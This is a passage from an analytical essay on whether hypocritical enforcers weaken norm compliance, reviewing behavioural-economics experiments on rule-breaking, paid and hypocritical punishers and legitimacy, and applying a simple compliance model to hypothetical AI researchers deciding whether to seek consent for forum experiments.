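| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% |

Visitors stole 7.92 percent of the pieces of wood after seeing the sign about past thefts, compared with 4.00 percent for the other three signs combined, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap between that sign and the one about well-behaved visitors could be due to chance. The 7.92 percent was also only 19 pieces, and one family could have taken several of them. The paper compares the signs only with each other, so it shows that telling visitors about past thefts works worse than asking them not to steal, but not that it works worse than having no sign.

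People who expose a hypocrite to discredit the criticism publicize rule-breaking, as the first kind of sign does, though usually by one offender rather than many. Gächter and colleagues tested the effect of a single offender in another experiment, in which participants repeated the traffic-light task while watching the recorded moves of up to six earlier players. With nobody to watch, 77 percent waited. One rule-breaker in a group of two or more cut this by about eight points, and when all six jumped the light, it fell to 55 percent. Watching only rule-followers made little difference. *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 7,033 people using a simple maze, where the rule was to take the path that paid less. Compliance was 60.2 percent when all seven earlier players had followed the rule and 54.5 percent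 when one had broken it.

Seeing someone break one norm can also lead people to break others. In *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024), participants saw one earlier player who had either reported a die roll honestly or lied about it for money. Seeing a liar raised rule-breaking by 20.6 percentage points when participants did the same task, and by 19.7 points when they instead had to say which side of a screen held more dots, a task in which wrong answers sometimes paid more. In a traffic-light task, which people saw as less similar to the die task, the increase was 6 points and could have been due to chance.

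Goerg and colleagues then hired people to catalogue library books. Some workers first had to read about celebrities who had evaded taxes and note down the amounts. They were 21 to 32 percentage points more likely to steal a pen from the desk than workers who hadn't read the articles, but they catalogued about as many books. If this carries over to AI research, Carla's experiment might make Dev laxer about similar rules, such as telling forum users that they are talking to a machine, without changing his views on system cards.

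Bad examples matter more than good ones among strangers, so compliance can decline over time. In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022), 842 students decided 20 times whether to give money to a charity or take money from it. Those who could see what others in their group did gave about 20 percent less than those who couldn't, because they followed the takers and ignored the givers. The decline stopped when students also learned which group members had correctly answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team, perhaps because this made them feel they had something in common. The experiment didn't rule out that the extra information itself also played a part. Members of a close research group may therefore resist a bad example better than strangers on social media.

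These experiments show that a visible violation spreads, but not that hypocrisy makes it spread further, because the rule-breakers in them hadn't condemned anybody. If Dev reacts only to evidence of what people do, a researcher who skipped consent and never criticised anyone would affect him as much as Carla does. Reliable figures showing that nearly all his colleagues ask for consent should also cancel the effect.

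### The enforcer may not believe in the norm

Carla knows more about research ethics than Dev does. If she skips consent when nobody is looking, he may conclude that she privately considers it a formality and is probably right. In the model, this lowers *m*.

Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, separated this inference from dislike of hypocrites. They first studied a campaign in Connecticut in which a volunteer in each town encouraged neighbours to install solar panels. More residents installed panels in towns where the volunteer had done so through the campaign. The researchers then described such a volunteer to 200 people online and asked how likely they would be to install panels, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 5.1 if the volunteer had installed panels and 4.0 if he hadn't.

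In the next experiment, about 400 participants also read that they had accidentally overheard what the volunteer really thought of solar power. The average was 4.9 when he had no panels but believed in them, and 2.5 when he had panels but didn't believe in them. If people had simply been punishing a hypocrite or copying his behaviour, the volunteer with panels should have persuaded more of them. Whether he had installed panels still made a small difference once participants knew what he believed, so belief probably isn't the whole explanation.

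Kraft-Todd and colleagues chose behaviours that few people practise or demand. A critic's private opinion probably matters less where a norm is already well established. If so, evidence that a critic doesn't believe in the norm should weaken the norm of limiting access to harmful models, which researchers still dispute, more than the norm of publishing system cards. The experiments also measured what people said they would do after someone recommended a behaviour, and nobody in them condemned anyone for not adopting it.

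An experimenter could test whether Dev is reacting to Carla's apparent disbelief in consent by giving him convincing evidence that she does believe in it and skipped it only because of a deadline. If her apparent disbelief had made him less willing to ask for consent, his willingness should recover, even though she still skipped it.

### Fewer people heed the condemnation

Dev could decide that skipping consent has become safer without changing his opinions about it. Condemnation hurts him mostly by influencing other people, such as the members of a hiring committee. *Champions and pariahs*, a survey experiment in the United States, found that when one country criticised another for human rights violations, the accused country's reputation suffered among people in a third country. If the people who would otherwise act on Carla's condemnation dismiss it, *a* falls and the sanction hurts Dev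 less.

An audience can find a critic much less credible and still mostly accept the message. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 people to imagine a talk by a climate researcher who recommended saving energy and one of six public policies. In one version he had a modest home and a low energy bill, and in the other a large home and a high bill. His average credibility, on a scale from −1 to +1, was 0.51 in the first version and 0.07 in the second. Support for the policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies. Support for the sixth, renewable energy, fell by only 0.07 points, which could have been chance.

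In a second study with 1,772 people, participants found a researcher who had cut back on flying or home energy use about as credible as one who had never used much. This is encouraging for Ana, who apologised and withdrew her paper. But both studies measured survey answers, and their climate researcher had no power to penalise anyone. A reviewer can still prevent an author from publishing a paper, even if readers think little of the reviewer.

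Unlike the previous two, this explanation depends on what Dev thinks *other people* know. Suppose Dev finds out about Carla's experiment but is sure that nobody else will. He has the same evidence about her conduct and beliefs as before, but the audience would still heed her. If he keeps asking for consent until the story becomes public and then stops, he is probably reacting to the weaker sanction.

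### Felt obligation weakens

Seeing someone break a rule can also make breaking it feel less wrong, separately from what it implies about the enforcer's beliefs. Gächter and colleagues showed 490 new participants people breaking the rule and asked how most people would judge the behaviour. Following the rule still seemed just as appropriate to participants, but breaking it seemed less inappropriate. Similarly, Dev may still think it admirable to ask for consent but no longer feel that he must.

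In a related finding, Goerg and colleagues estimated that participants who had seen a rule-breaker gave less weight, relative to money, to doing what others considered appropriate. The estimate assumes that participants' idea of what was appropriate hadn't changed, but the ratings collected by Gächter and colleagues suggest that it might have. Either change would lower *m*, so which one happened makes little difference to Dev's decision.

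To isolate this effect, an experimenter would have to remove the other effects. Dev would need to know exactly how many of his peers ask for consent, have good evidence that Carla believes in asking, and make his choice where nobody could find out. If learning about her experiment still made him less willing to ask, his sense of obligation must have weakened.

### The condemnation looks selfish

Perhaps Carla's friends and rivals work on the same topic, and she has rejected only her rivals' papers. Dev may then decide that she used consent as a pretext. This is different from thinking that she doesn't believe in the norm, because people can believe in a rule and still enforce it only when they benefit. Even a critic without rivals can benefit, since *Champions and pariahs* also found that criticising another country improved the critic's own image.

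Suspicion that the critic has a selfish motive mainly lowers *a*, because people who suspect her will discount what she says. It also makes her condemnation weaker evidence of what the field disapproves of, which could weaken Dev's sense of obligation. An experimenter could test the effect of motive by varying what the critic gains while keeping her conduct the same. If motive is what matters, people should distrust a blameless reviewer who gains from a rejection, and they should forgive a hypocrite who harms her own interests by condemning a close collaborator. Economists have run experiments on punishers who profit from punishing, which are closer to this test than any study of climate researchers or solar panels.

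### Anger at the hypocrite

The changes described so far would all reduce compliance, but people who are angry at a hypocrite might follow the rule more strictly. Many people in Britain were furious when Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, travelled across England during the 2020 lockdown. Someone that angry might keep to the rules to avoid being like him, or insist that everyone else keep to them.

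Bicchieri and colleagues looked for a related effect in their maze experiment. They divided participants by whether they saw a striped dress in a photograph as blue and black or as white and gold. They expected a lone violator from the other group to make people comply more, but violations reduced compliance about as much whichever group the violator belonged to. The researchers noted that the task was morally neutral, and people have no reason to be angry about a wrong turn in a maze, so the result is weak evidence about anger over violations of a norm that people care about.

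Exposing a hypocrite could also strengthen a norm by making more people aware of it, even if nobody gets angry. In *Call me by your name*, Gruffydd-Jones argues that when the Chinese Communist Party publicises racial discrimination in the United States, it may draw attention to human rights norms that it normally censors. A hobbyist who has never heard that forum experiments need consent might learn it from a public row about Carla. If awareness is responsible, compliance should rise most among people who didn't know the norm, whereas if anger is responsible, it should rise most among the angriest people, including those who already knew the norm well.

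### Other enforcers fall silent

Carla's exposure may also frighten other reviewers. Someone who once ran a careless study, or isn't sure how an old project would look today, may stop objecting to missing consent procedures for fear of being next, which lowers *p*. There are experiments on whether enforcers keep quiet for this reason. In this explanation, unlike the others, the enforcers change their behaviour first. Reviews should contain fewer objections, and compliance should eventually fall even among new students who have never heard of Carla, because they receive fewer complaints.

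### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Before Dev hears about Carla, he thinks that there is an even chance someone will condemn him if he skips consent, that 80 percent of the audience would heed the condemnation, and that half his peers ask for consent. Afterwards, *p*, *S* and *k* stay the same, but *a*, *n* and *m* fall.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sanction (*p* × *a* × *S*) | 0.5 × 0.8 × 15 = 6 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 15 = 3.75 |
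| Pull of peers (*k* × *n*) | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Felt obligation (*m*) | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 6.95 |

If getting consent would take Dev nine weeks, he asks for it before the enforcer's inconsistency is exposed and skips it afterwards. A colleague who could get consent in four weeks keeps asking, and one who would need fourteen never asked. Only researchers who would need more than 6.95 weeks and no more than 11 change what they do.

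The harm from Carla's hypocrisy therefore depends on how many people are in that range. If 100 researchers need between 0 and 20 weeks to comply, spread evenly, the number who comply falls from 55 to about 35. If half need three weeks and half need fifteen, nobody changes, even though all 100 may have lost respect for Carla. When Gächter and colleagues asked people whether they would wait at the light if various shares of other players did, 20 percent said they would always wait, 34 percent said they never would, and 31 percent said they would only if enough others did. The rest showed no consistent pattern.

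Researchers may also notice that fewer of their colleagues comply, which lowers *n* again. With costs spread evenly and *k* at 4, each percentage-point drop in people's estimate of *n* reduces compliance by only another fifth of a point, so the decline soon levels off. Compliance would fall further if peers had more influence or if many researchers had costs just below the new total.

Anger would add a term to the left-hand side. If it were worth two weeks to Dev, the total after the exposure would be 8.95, and he would still just barely skip consent. Anger worth 4.05 weeks would bring the total back to 11, and if it were worth more, some people who had never complied would start to. Silence among reviewers would lower the total. If *p* fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and there was no anger, the total would be 5.45.

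A hobbyist has much less to lose from academic disapproval. If *S* is 2 instead of 15 and everything else is the same, Carla's inconsistency lowers the total from 5.8 to 3.7, and the weaker sanction accounts for only 0.3 of that drop. For Dev, it accounts for 2.25 of a 4.05 drop. Replacing Carla with a reviewer whom everyone trusts could therefore reverse more than half of Dev's drop. It would help very little with the hobbyist, who would respond more to evidence that other hobbyists ask for consent.

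## Experiments on punishers who break the rule or profit from punishing

Economists studying informal sanctions usually use money in place of condemnation. In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. Some or all of them can then reduce other players' earnings. The norm is to give, so a player who gives little but fines someone else for giving little is punishing hypocritically. The game leaves out most of what happens when Carla rejects a paper, but experimenters can see exactly what people do after a hypocrite punishes them, whereas many studies of hypocrisy measure only what people think of the hypocrite.

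### One round of the game

In *Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024), four players start each round with 20 tokens and can put tokens into a shared pot. The experimenter pays every player half of the pot's total, so a player who gives one token gets back only half a token, while the group gets two. If all four give everything, each ends up with 40 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. But a player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends up with 50.

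One player, D, then sees what the others gave and can take tokens away from them. Punishing costs D nothing and D can't keep the tokens. With invented figures, a round might go like this:

| Player | Gives | Keeps | Share of the pot | D takes away | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| B | 18 | 2 | 24 | 4 | 22 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 24 | 12 | 27 |
| D (punisher) | 5 | 15 | 24 | – | 39 |

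D gave only 5 tokens but fined C for giving the same amount and B for giving 18. The fines could still increase giving. If C had given all 20 tokens and escaped the fine, C would have ended up with 31.5 tokens instead of 27. C therefore has a financial reason to give more in the next round, whatever C thinks of D.

### Letting only the better contributor punish

*Legitimate Punishment, Feedback, and the Enforcement of Cooperation* (Faillo, Grieco and Zarri, 2013) tested what happens when players' right to punish depends on their own contributions. The participants were 168 students at the University of Trento, who earned 15.70 euros on average. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, and each player received 40 percent of the total contributed to the group's pot. In the ordinary condition, players could pay to punish anyone else in their group, and each punishment point removed a tenth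 of what the target had earned that round. In the restricted condition, players could punish only those who contributed less than they did.

*Let's See You Do Better* defends a rule similar to this restriction, that you may criticise people only by a standard you meet better than they do. The restriction stops two players who gave nothing from fining each other and a low contributor from fining a high one, but it still lets a player who gave two tokens fine a player who gave one.

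Groups gave more under the restriction. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen restricted group would have given more than a randomly chosen ordinary group about 79 percent of the time. With only 14 groups in each condition, the true size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper prints a p-value of 0.08 for this comparison, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.01. Players under the restriction also earned more, whereas several earlier experiments had found that punishment made people give more but left them poorer, since fines destroy money.

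The restriction could have helped for at least two reasons. First, it protected good contributors. In the ordinary condition, 19.5 percent of punishment points went to players who had given more than the person punishing them, and above-average contributors tended to give less after receiving points. Second, the restriction may have made fines more persuasive. Low contributors gave more after a fine only when the rules guaranteed that the punisher had given more than they had. This second pattern bears more directly on hypocrisy, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions because the experimenters didn't assign fines at random.

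In a third condition, Faillo and colleagues kept the restriction but hid what higher contributors gave. Each player saw only the group's average and the contributions of members who had given less than that player. The restriction then no longer raised contributions above those in the ordinary condition.

Players in the third condition knew that anyone who fined them must have given more, but this didn't help much when they couldn't see what the punisher had done. If the result carries over to conferences, assuring authors that reviewers always get consent would help little. It would be better to have reviewers publish their own consent procedures, so that an author like Dev could see them.

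But the missing information might have mattered for reasons unrelated to the punishers' integrity. Players who couldn't see the highest contribution also couldn't tell how much they had to give to avoid fines, and they had fewer good examples to copy. Faillo and colleagues didn't run a condition in which anyone could punish anyone and the high contributors were hidden, so it's unclear whether players need to see good conduct from punishers in particular or just from someone.

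Visible good conduct didn't always help, either. In the ordinary condition, below-average contributors raised their giving less when the top contributor was further ahead of them. Faillo and colleagues suspect that below-average contributors took this generosity to mean somebody else was paying for the project.

### Punishers who demand more than they give

Hoeft and Mill, by contrast, let only one player in each group punish, however little that player contributed. They divided 384 people in Bonn into 96 groups of four and randomly picked a punisher in each group, who kept the role for all 30 rounds. Half the punishers could take away up to 30 tokens a round, just enough to cancel what the other three players would gain by contributing nothing. The rest could take away up to 120, enough to leave the other players with nothing. At each level of power, players in half the groups could see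 what each player had contributed, while players in the other half saw only the group's total.

Across all groups, 83 percent of punishers fined someone who had given more than they had in at least one of the 30 rounds. A punisher could have done this innocently in an early round while trying to bring the whole group up to full contributions. But most of these punishers did it often, and the rate among them was 45 to 77 percent of rounds, depending on the condition.

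| Average tokens per round (Hoeft and Mill) | Punisher gave | Others gave | Highest contribution the punisher still fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited power, contributions hidden | 8.29 | 15.27 | 14.05 |
| Limited power, contributions visible | 9.48 | 16.62 | 13.32 |
| High power, contributions hidden | 7.51 | 16.02 | 15.34 |
| High power, contributions visible | 12.25 | 16.87 | 12.78 |

The other players gave 16.19 tokens on average and the punishers gave 9.38, a large difference of 1.1 standard deviations. The other players gave more as the game went on, in every condition. If seeing a hypocritical punisher had discouraged them, they should have given less when contributions were visible. Under punishers with limited power, they instead gave slightly more, and their giving rose faster over time, even though they could see the punisher giving far less.

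Hoeft and Mill also checked whether players followed the punisher's example. They hardly did, though they gave slightly more when a visible punisher was exceptionally generous. Players responded much more to fines. They gave more after being fined, especially if the fine was big, and slightly less when they hadn't been fined.

They probably didn't approve of what the punishers did. Hoeft and Mill cite a follow-up study of a similar game, which found that people in every role, as well as outsiders, considered it inappropriate to punish someone who had given more than the punisher. So people can disapprove of an enforcer's hypocrisy and still comply, at least when the enforcer can take their money.

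The fines worked whether or not anyone respected the punisher. In the model of compliance introduced earlier, hypocrisy weakens a sanction by lowering *a*, the share of the audience that heeds a condemnation. Hoeft and Mill's punishers didn't need an audience, because the other players couldn't leave, retaliate or appeal, and a player who gave an amount that the punisher had fined before had about a 90 percent chance of receiving another fine. A platform that can remove a hobbyist's model has this kind of power, as does a reviewer whose recommendation the conference always follows, but a professor who condemns the hobbyist on social media doesn't.

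Unlike Carla, the punishers also never claimed to give generously, and in half the groups everyone could see that they didn't. They were closer to the "honest hypocrites" in Jordan and colleagues' experiments, and people judged those hypocrites no more harshly than silent offenders. Nobody in Bonn found out partway through that a punisher they had believed to be generous was cheating, so the experiment can't show how people react when a punisher is exposed.

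### Punishers who profit

An enforcer can profit from punishing without being a hypocrite, and vice versa. Hoeft and Mill's punishers broke the rule they enforced and also collected half the tokens their fines brought in. Experiments on profitable punishment usually separate the two by never giving punishers the chance to break the rule.

Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, argued that profit makes punishment less informative. People usually take a fine as a sign that its target did something wrong. When participants knew that the enforcer could make money by punishing, they stopped drawing this conclusion, and punishment had much less influence on behaviour. Observers in the experiment had to work out from the punishment whether someone had lied. An engineer who sees a company condemn a competitor and can't check the accusation is in a similar position. If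 the company stands to win the competitor's customers, its condemnation is weaker evidence that the competitor did anything wrong.

*Norm-Signalling Punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022) studied people who knew what they had done but weren't sure whether it was wrong. The experiment put 883 British participants in groups of three. Player B chose between a communal project, which paid all three players £8, and an exclusive project, which paid £12 each to B and one other player and £6 to the third. Before B chose, Player A could attach a £2 fee that both beneficiaries would pay if B picked the exclusive project. B would still get £10 after the fee, so the exclusive project remained more profitable for B.

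In one condition, Player A was left out, so A could use the fee to protect A's earnings. In the other, Player C was left out and A was one of the beneficiaries, so a fee could help only C and might cost A £2. B's payoffs were the same in both conditions. Each B said what they would do with and without the fee.

| Player B's choices (Nosenzo and colleagues) | Fee could benefit the punisher | Fee could benefit only someone else |
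|---|---|---|
| Chose the communal project without a fee | 47.2% | 38.5% |
| Chose the communal project with a fee | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| Switched towards the communal project because of the fee | 14.1% | 20.9% |
| Switched away from it because of the fee | 13.4% | 4.1% |

The self-serving fee had almost no net effect, because nearly as many people switched away from the communal project as towards it. The unselfish fee raised the share choosing that project by about 17 percentage points. The figures on backfiring are based on few people, roughly 19 in one condition and 6 in the other. The share choosing the communal project was also lower to begin with in the unselfish condition, so part of that fee's advantage may be that there was more room to improve. With a fee in place, the two conditions differed by only 7.5 points, which could be due to chance.

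Other participants, who didn't yet know which role they would play, judged how appropriate each project was on a five-point scale and guessed how others would judge it. When the punisher was the person left out, they expected others to rate the communal project 1.76 points more appropriate than the exclusive one without a fee. With a self-serving fee, the gap shrank to 0.62, so the fee in effect made selfishness look more acceptable. An unselfish fee widened the gap from 1.11 to 1.41. Perhaps participants thought that B was entitled to retaliate against someone trying to pressure them, which is different from doubting that the norm exists. The unselfish punisher also risked their own money, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an unselfish motive from that of a willingness to pay.

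In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid some people to punish others. In their first experiment, 950 Americans decided whether to keep $20 or split it evenly with a stranger, knowing that a lottery would select some games to be played for real money. Some participants had no punisher. Others had a punisher who could take $5 or $10 from them whether or not they split the money, and half of these punishers would get a bonus for doing so. About 58 percent of people split the money when there was no punisher, 59 percent when the punisher was unpaid, and 49 percent when the punisher was paid. Unpaid punishers therefore didn't improve cooperation in this game. Paying them reduced cooperation modestly, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

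People might reasonably fear that a paid punisher will fine them even if they share. In a second experiment with 668 participants and 12 rounds, paid punishers fined 23 percent of players who shared and 72 percent of those who kept everything, compared with 8 percent and 51 percent for unpaid punishers. At those rates, if each fine were $10, a player facing a paid punisher would end up with $12.80 on average by keeping the money and $7.70 by sharing it, so sharing would cost $5.10. With an unpaid punisher, it would cost $5.70. People shared less under paid punishers even though sharing was slightly cheaper. The drop began in the first round with a paid punisher, before players had experienced any fines from one.

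Participants shared less when they were told their punisher was paid, even when the punishment was perfectly fair. Alam and Rai told 994 new participants that they had either a paid or an unpaid punisher, but secretly programmed the punisher to fine everyone who kept the money and nobody who shared it. Sharing increased in both conditions over eight rounds, but the difference between them was about as large at the end as at the start.

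In a fourth experiment, with 1,011 people, Alam and Rai told some participants that the punisher could fine only those who kept everything. Among these participants, paying the punisher made almost no difference to how many shared. The new rule removed the danger of being fined for sharing, but it also made clear what the punishment was for, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Like the restriction in Trento, the rule worked by limiting whom a punisher could target, but it didn't require the punisher to behave better than anyone else.

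Profit also seemed to change what people thought the game was about. Among 403 people who read a description of it, 72 percent of those told about a paid punisher thought the purpose was to earn as much as possible rather than to reach a fair outcome, compared with 53 percent of those told about an unpaid one. Even so, when Alam and Rai told 399 participants who depended on someone else's generosity to earn as much as they could and let them pick a punisher, about 43 percent chose a paid one, 25 percent an unpaid one and 33 percent none. Those who chose a paid punisher could expect $4.87 on average, about a dollar less than if they had chosen none. By analogy, the public might welcome AI companies policing one another because competitors have an incentive to look for faults, without noticing that the same incentive makes their accusations less persuasive to the accused.

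### When the motive matters

In Hoeft and Mill's experiment in Bonn, punishers profited from their fines, yet the other players gave more and more. The self-serving punishers in the British and American experiments achieved little or did harm. The most likely reason is that the sanctions differed in strength. The punishers in Bonn could, and consistently did, make it unprofitable to give nothing. In the British experiment, the exclusive project still paid more after the fee. In the American one, even after a $10 fine, a player who kept the money had as much as an unfined player who had shared it.

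People may comply with a strong and reliable sanction whoever imposes it, and care about the enforcer's character only when the sanction is too weak to secure compliance by itself. This is a guess from comparing studies that also differed in their games, countries and number of rounds. To test it, experimenters would have to vary the strength of the sanction and the punisher's motive in the same game. If the guess is right, perceived hypocrisy could weaken compliance with AI research norms, because many of the sanctions behind them are weak. For example, a company that loses only a little goodwill by publishing its system card late might accept that loss.

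None of these experiments isolates the effect of hypocrisy when sanctions are weak. The punishers in Britain and the United States had no opportunity to do what they punished, while those in Bonn were both hypocritical and self-interested. To separate hypocrisy from self-interest, an experiment would need to compare a punisher who breaks the rule but gains nothing by enforcing it with one who follows the rule and profits from enforcing it.

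### Telling people that the norm is shared

If a punisher's motive makes people doubt that they are doing anything wrong, showing them that others consider it wrong might help. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021) tested this in *Deviant or Wrong?* with 418 participants at the University of Pennsylvania. In their game, an investor could send half or all of $4 to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the money, and the investor could ask for at least half of the tripled amount back. In some conditions, a trustee who refused such a request paid a $2.50 fine. The fine didn't go to the investor, but the investor gained if the trustee returned the money. Refusing was always more profitable, even with the fine, because meeting the request cost the trustee $3 if the investor had sent $2 and $6 if the investor had sent $4.

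Some trustees also read a true statement that most participants in an earlier survey thought trustees should return at least half (injunctive information). Others read that most trustees in an earlier experiment had returned at least half (descriptive information).

| Average share of the money returned (Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao) | Request cost $3 | Request cost $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 28.7% | 36.5% |
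| Injunctive information, no fine | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| Descriptive information, no fine | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| Fine, no information | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Fine and injunctive information | 42.7% | 31.6% |
| Fine and descriptive information | 32.1% | 22.2% |

Neither the fine nor the information had much effect alone. Together, the fine and the injunctive information raised the average share returned from 28.7 to 42.7 percent, but only when meeting the request cost little. When it was expensive, the fine and the descriptive information together made trustees return much less. Bicchieri and colleagues hadn't expected this, so they collected more data in the conditions with descriptive information to check the result, then ran another study to explain it. The claim about what most trustees did didn't mention how much money was involved, and people seemed to think it didn't apply when the cost was high.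 A fine based on it therefore seemed unjustified.

The results are tentative because each condition had only about 30 to 50 trustees, and the main comparisons treated each trustee's repeated choices as separate observations. Still, they suggest how a critic with something to gain could be more persuasive. An AI company criticising a smaller rival for publishing no system card could point out that most researchers think a model should come with one. Saying that most developers publish one would be riskier if those developers are large companies and the rival has six employees. The rival could reply that the comparison doesn't apply to it, and might then see the whole criticism as an attempt to burden a competitor.

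### Enforcers who hold back

Hoeft and Mill's experiment gives some support to the worry that scrutiny will make reviewers with something to hide object less. Among punishers with high power, those whose contributions were visible gave more than those whose contributions were hidden, but they also demanded less. The highest contribution they still fined averaged 12.78 tokens, compared with 15.34 for punishers with hidden contributions. In the last five rounds, 17 percent of them fined people for giving 19 of their 20 tokens, compared with 46 percent of the other group.

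Visible punishers therefore reduced their inconsistency by both giving more and demanding less. The other players didn't give less as a result. They gave an average of 16.87 tokens under visible punishers and 16.02 under hidden ones. The outcome might have been worse if those punishers had lowered their demands without raising their own contributions. Visibility made no reliable difference to what punishers with limited power gave or demanded. Hoeft and Mill suggest that very powerful punishers may come to see their position as a responsibility, but the experiment wasn't designed to test explanations.

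Enforcers also hold back when enforcement costs them something. In the British experiment, 48.6 percent of the players who could impose a fee did so when it could protect their own earnings, but only 24.5 percent did when it could help only a stranger. The unselfish fee was the one that worked, but at that rate of use it would have raised the overall share choosing the communal project from 38.5 to only about 43 percent. Nosenzo and colleagues found that the share reached 55.4 percent when every B faced a fee. An AI research community that listened only to critics with nothing to gain might similarly hear very little criticism.

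Someone who criticises a company without being asked may be giving something up to do so, which should make the criticism more credible. But experiments by Jordan and colleagues found that condemning others also makes people look virtuous, and someone with a secret to hide has an extra reason to want that. Observers who can't see what a volunteer critic has given up may suspect that person more than they suspect a reviewer whose job is to check for consent.

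### What differs outside the laboratory

The stakes in these experiments were much smaller than a career or a product launch. Participants in Bonn and Trento earned about 15 euros, and Nosenzo and colleagues paid only one participant in 20 according to the outcome of the game. Larger stakes might change the results in either direction. In the Pennsylvania experiment, doubling the cost of compliance from $3 to $6 eliminated the benefit of combining a fine with injunctive information, so a method that works for a few dollars may not work when compliance delays a model by a month.

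The players were also strangers. In Trento, the computer gave everyone a new label each round, so players couldn't build a reputation or pursue a grudge. Dev knows who Carla is, will probably meet her at conferences for years, and may discuss her experiment with everyone in his department. He could become angrier with her than players in Bonn were with an anonymous punisher, or more afraid to offend her.

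The biggest difference is that these experiments mostly used money in place of reputation. A fine takes effect even if nobody else sees it, so the Bonn experiment probably understates how much hypocrisy weakens a condemnation. Disapproval can still influence people without a fine. Faillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Masclet and others in which players could assign one another disapproval points that cost the recipient nothing. Low contributors who received more of these points gave significantly more in the next round.

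Alam and Rai list social disapproval and moral condemnation among the motives that future experiments should study. An experimenter could have punishers send public messages of disapproval instead of imposing fines, and let future partners read the messages before choosing whom to play with. A hypocrite's message would then hurt its target only to the extent that those partners acted on it.

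## When officials and advisers break their own rules

A government can impose much bigger fines than the punishers in Bonn could, but the police can't watch everyone, so most laws depend on people who would obey them even if nobody was looking. Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, argues that many of these people obey because they see the authorities as legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience apart from any penalty. If he is right, an official who breaks the rules could reduce compliance even though the fines stay the same. Few AI research norms carry a fine, so a loss of legitimacy could harm them more than it harms laws.

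### Legitimacy and its critics

Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law* rests on the premise that people who regard legal authorities as more legitimate "are less likely to break any laws" (quoted in Nagin and Telep's 2020 *Procedural justice and legal compliance*). Tyler argues that people grant legitimacy to authorities who treat them with respect, make decisions neutrally and let them explain themselves. Researchers call this treatment procedural justice. In the model of Dev's decision, legitimacy would be part of *m*, his felt obligation.

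Tyler's early evidence came from asking people about their attitudes and conduct. *Flouting the Law* (Nadler, 2005) recounts that people were more likely to report obeying everyday laws, such as those on littering, noise and parking, if they believed that the forbidden act was wrong or that the law in general deserved respect. In *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing*, Tyler (2015) later argued that authorities who had relied mainly on sanctions for decades had failed to deal with the public's distrust.

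Nagin and Telep doubt that fair treatment causes obedience. In a 2017 exchange with Tyler, summarised in *Procedural Justice Theory and Public Policy*, they called it premature to apply procedural justice theory to policing without better causal studies. In 2020 they reviewed newer research and still found little evidence that policies for fairer treatment lead people to see the police as more legitimate and therefore break fewer laws. Someone raised in a family that trusted the police might describe an officer as fair and also pay every parking ticket, without one causing the other.

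Nagin and Telep object that nobody has run the right randomised trial, but they also think that people form their view of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, neighbours and family, so a few polite encounters can't change it much. They doubt that legitimacy has much effect on robbery or assault, which people consider wrong whoever enforces the law. They still favour fair treatment for its own sake.

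Both points apply to AI research, but they have different implications. Most researchers probably think it wrong to deceive vulnerable people on a support forum, whatever they think of the reviewers who enforce that norm. But a new doctoral student has little experience with conference committees or AI companies, so one scandal might influence them more.

Tyler's theory also mostly concerns how officials treat the people they deal with directly. Hardly anyone who hears about an official's misconduct has met the official. Nadler wanted to know what happens when people only hear about an injustice.

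### From one unjust law to others

Nadler tested what she calls the flouting thesis, that people who see one law as unjust become more willing to break unrelated ones. In her first experiment, 98 students read six newspaper-style stories, three of which described laws or bills. One bill would let landlords search tenants' homes without a warrant. Half the students read versions that stressed the benefits, such as evicting drug dealers, and half read versions that stressed the harm. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, a different experimenter asked them how likely they were to do eight illegal things, including speeding, copying software and eating food in a shop without paying.

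Students who had read about unjust laws rated themselves more likely to break the law overall, by 0.41 standard deviations. Nadler assigned the stories at random, so they probably caused the difference. But the study measured only what students said they would do. It also had no group that read neutral stories, so stories about good laws may have made students more law-abiding, rather than stories about unjust laws making them less so.

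Two further experiments used mock jurors. Most participants read about David Cash, a young man who walked away while his friend was assaulting a seven-year-old girl, whom the friend then murdered. Some read that Cash got a year in prison and others that he went unpunished. Participants then judged an unrelated case, in which a homeless man had stolen a shopping trolley. Because of his earlier convictions, he would go to prison for life if found guilty. The evidence left no doubt that he had taken the trolley, and the judge told jurors to apply the law whatever their sympathies. Nadler therefore counted a not-guilty verdict as non-compliance.

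| Share voting not guilty (Nadler) | Cash unpunished | No story about Cash | Cash imprisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female students | 46% | 42% | 32% |
| Male students | 38% | 38% | 57% |
| All students | 43% | 40% | 41% |
| Adults recruited online | 39% | 24% | 16% |

Among students, the story about Cash made no overall difference. Women moved in the direction Nadler expected, but men moved in the opposite direction. The online experiment, with 149 adults, supported the thesis for both sexes. But the gap between those who read that Cash went free and those who read nothing about him could be due to chance, so this experiment also doesn't show whether injustice weakens compliance or justice strengthens it.

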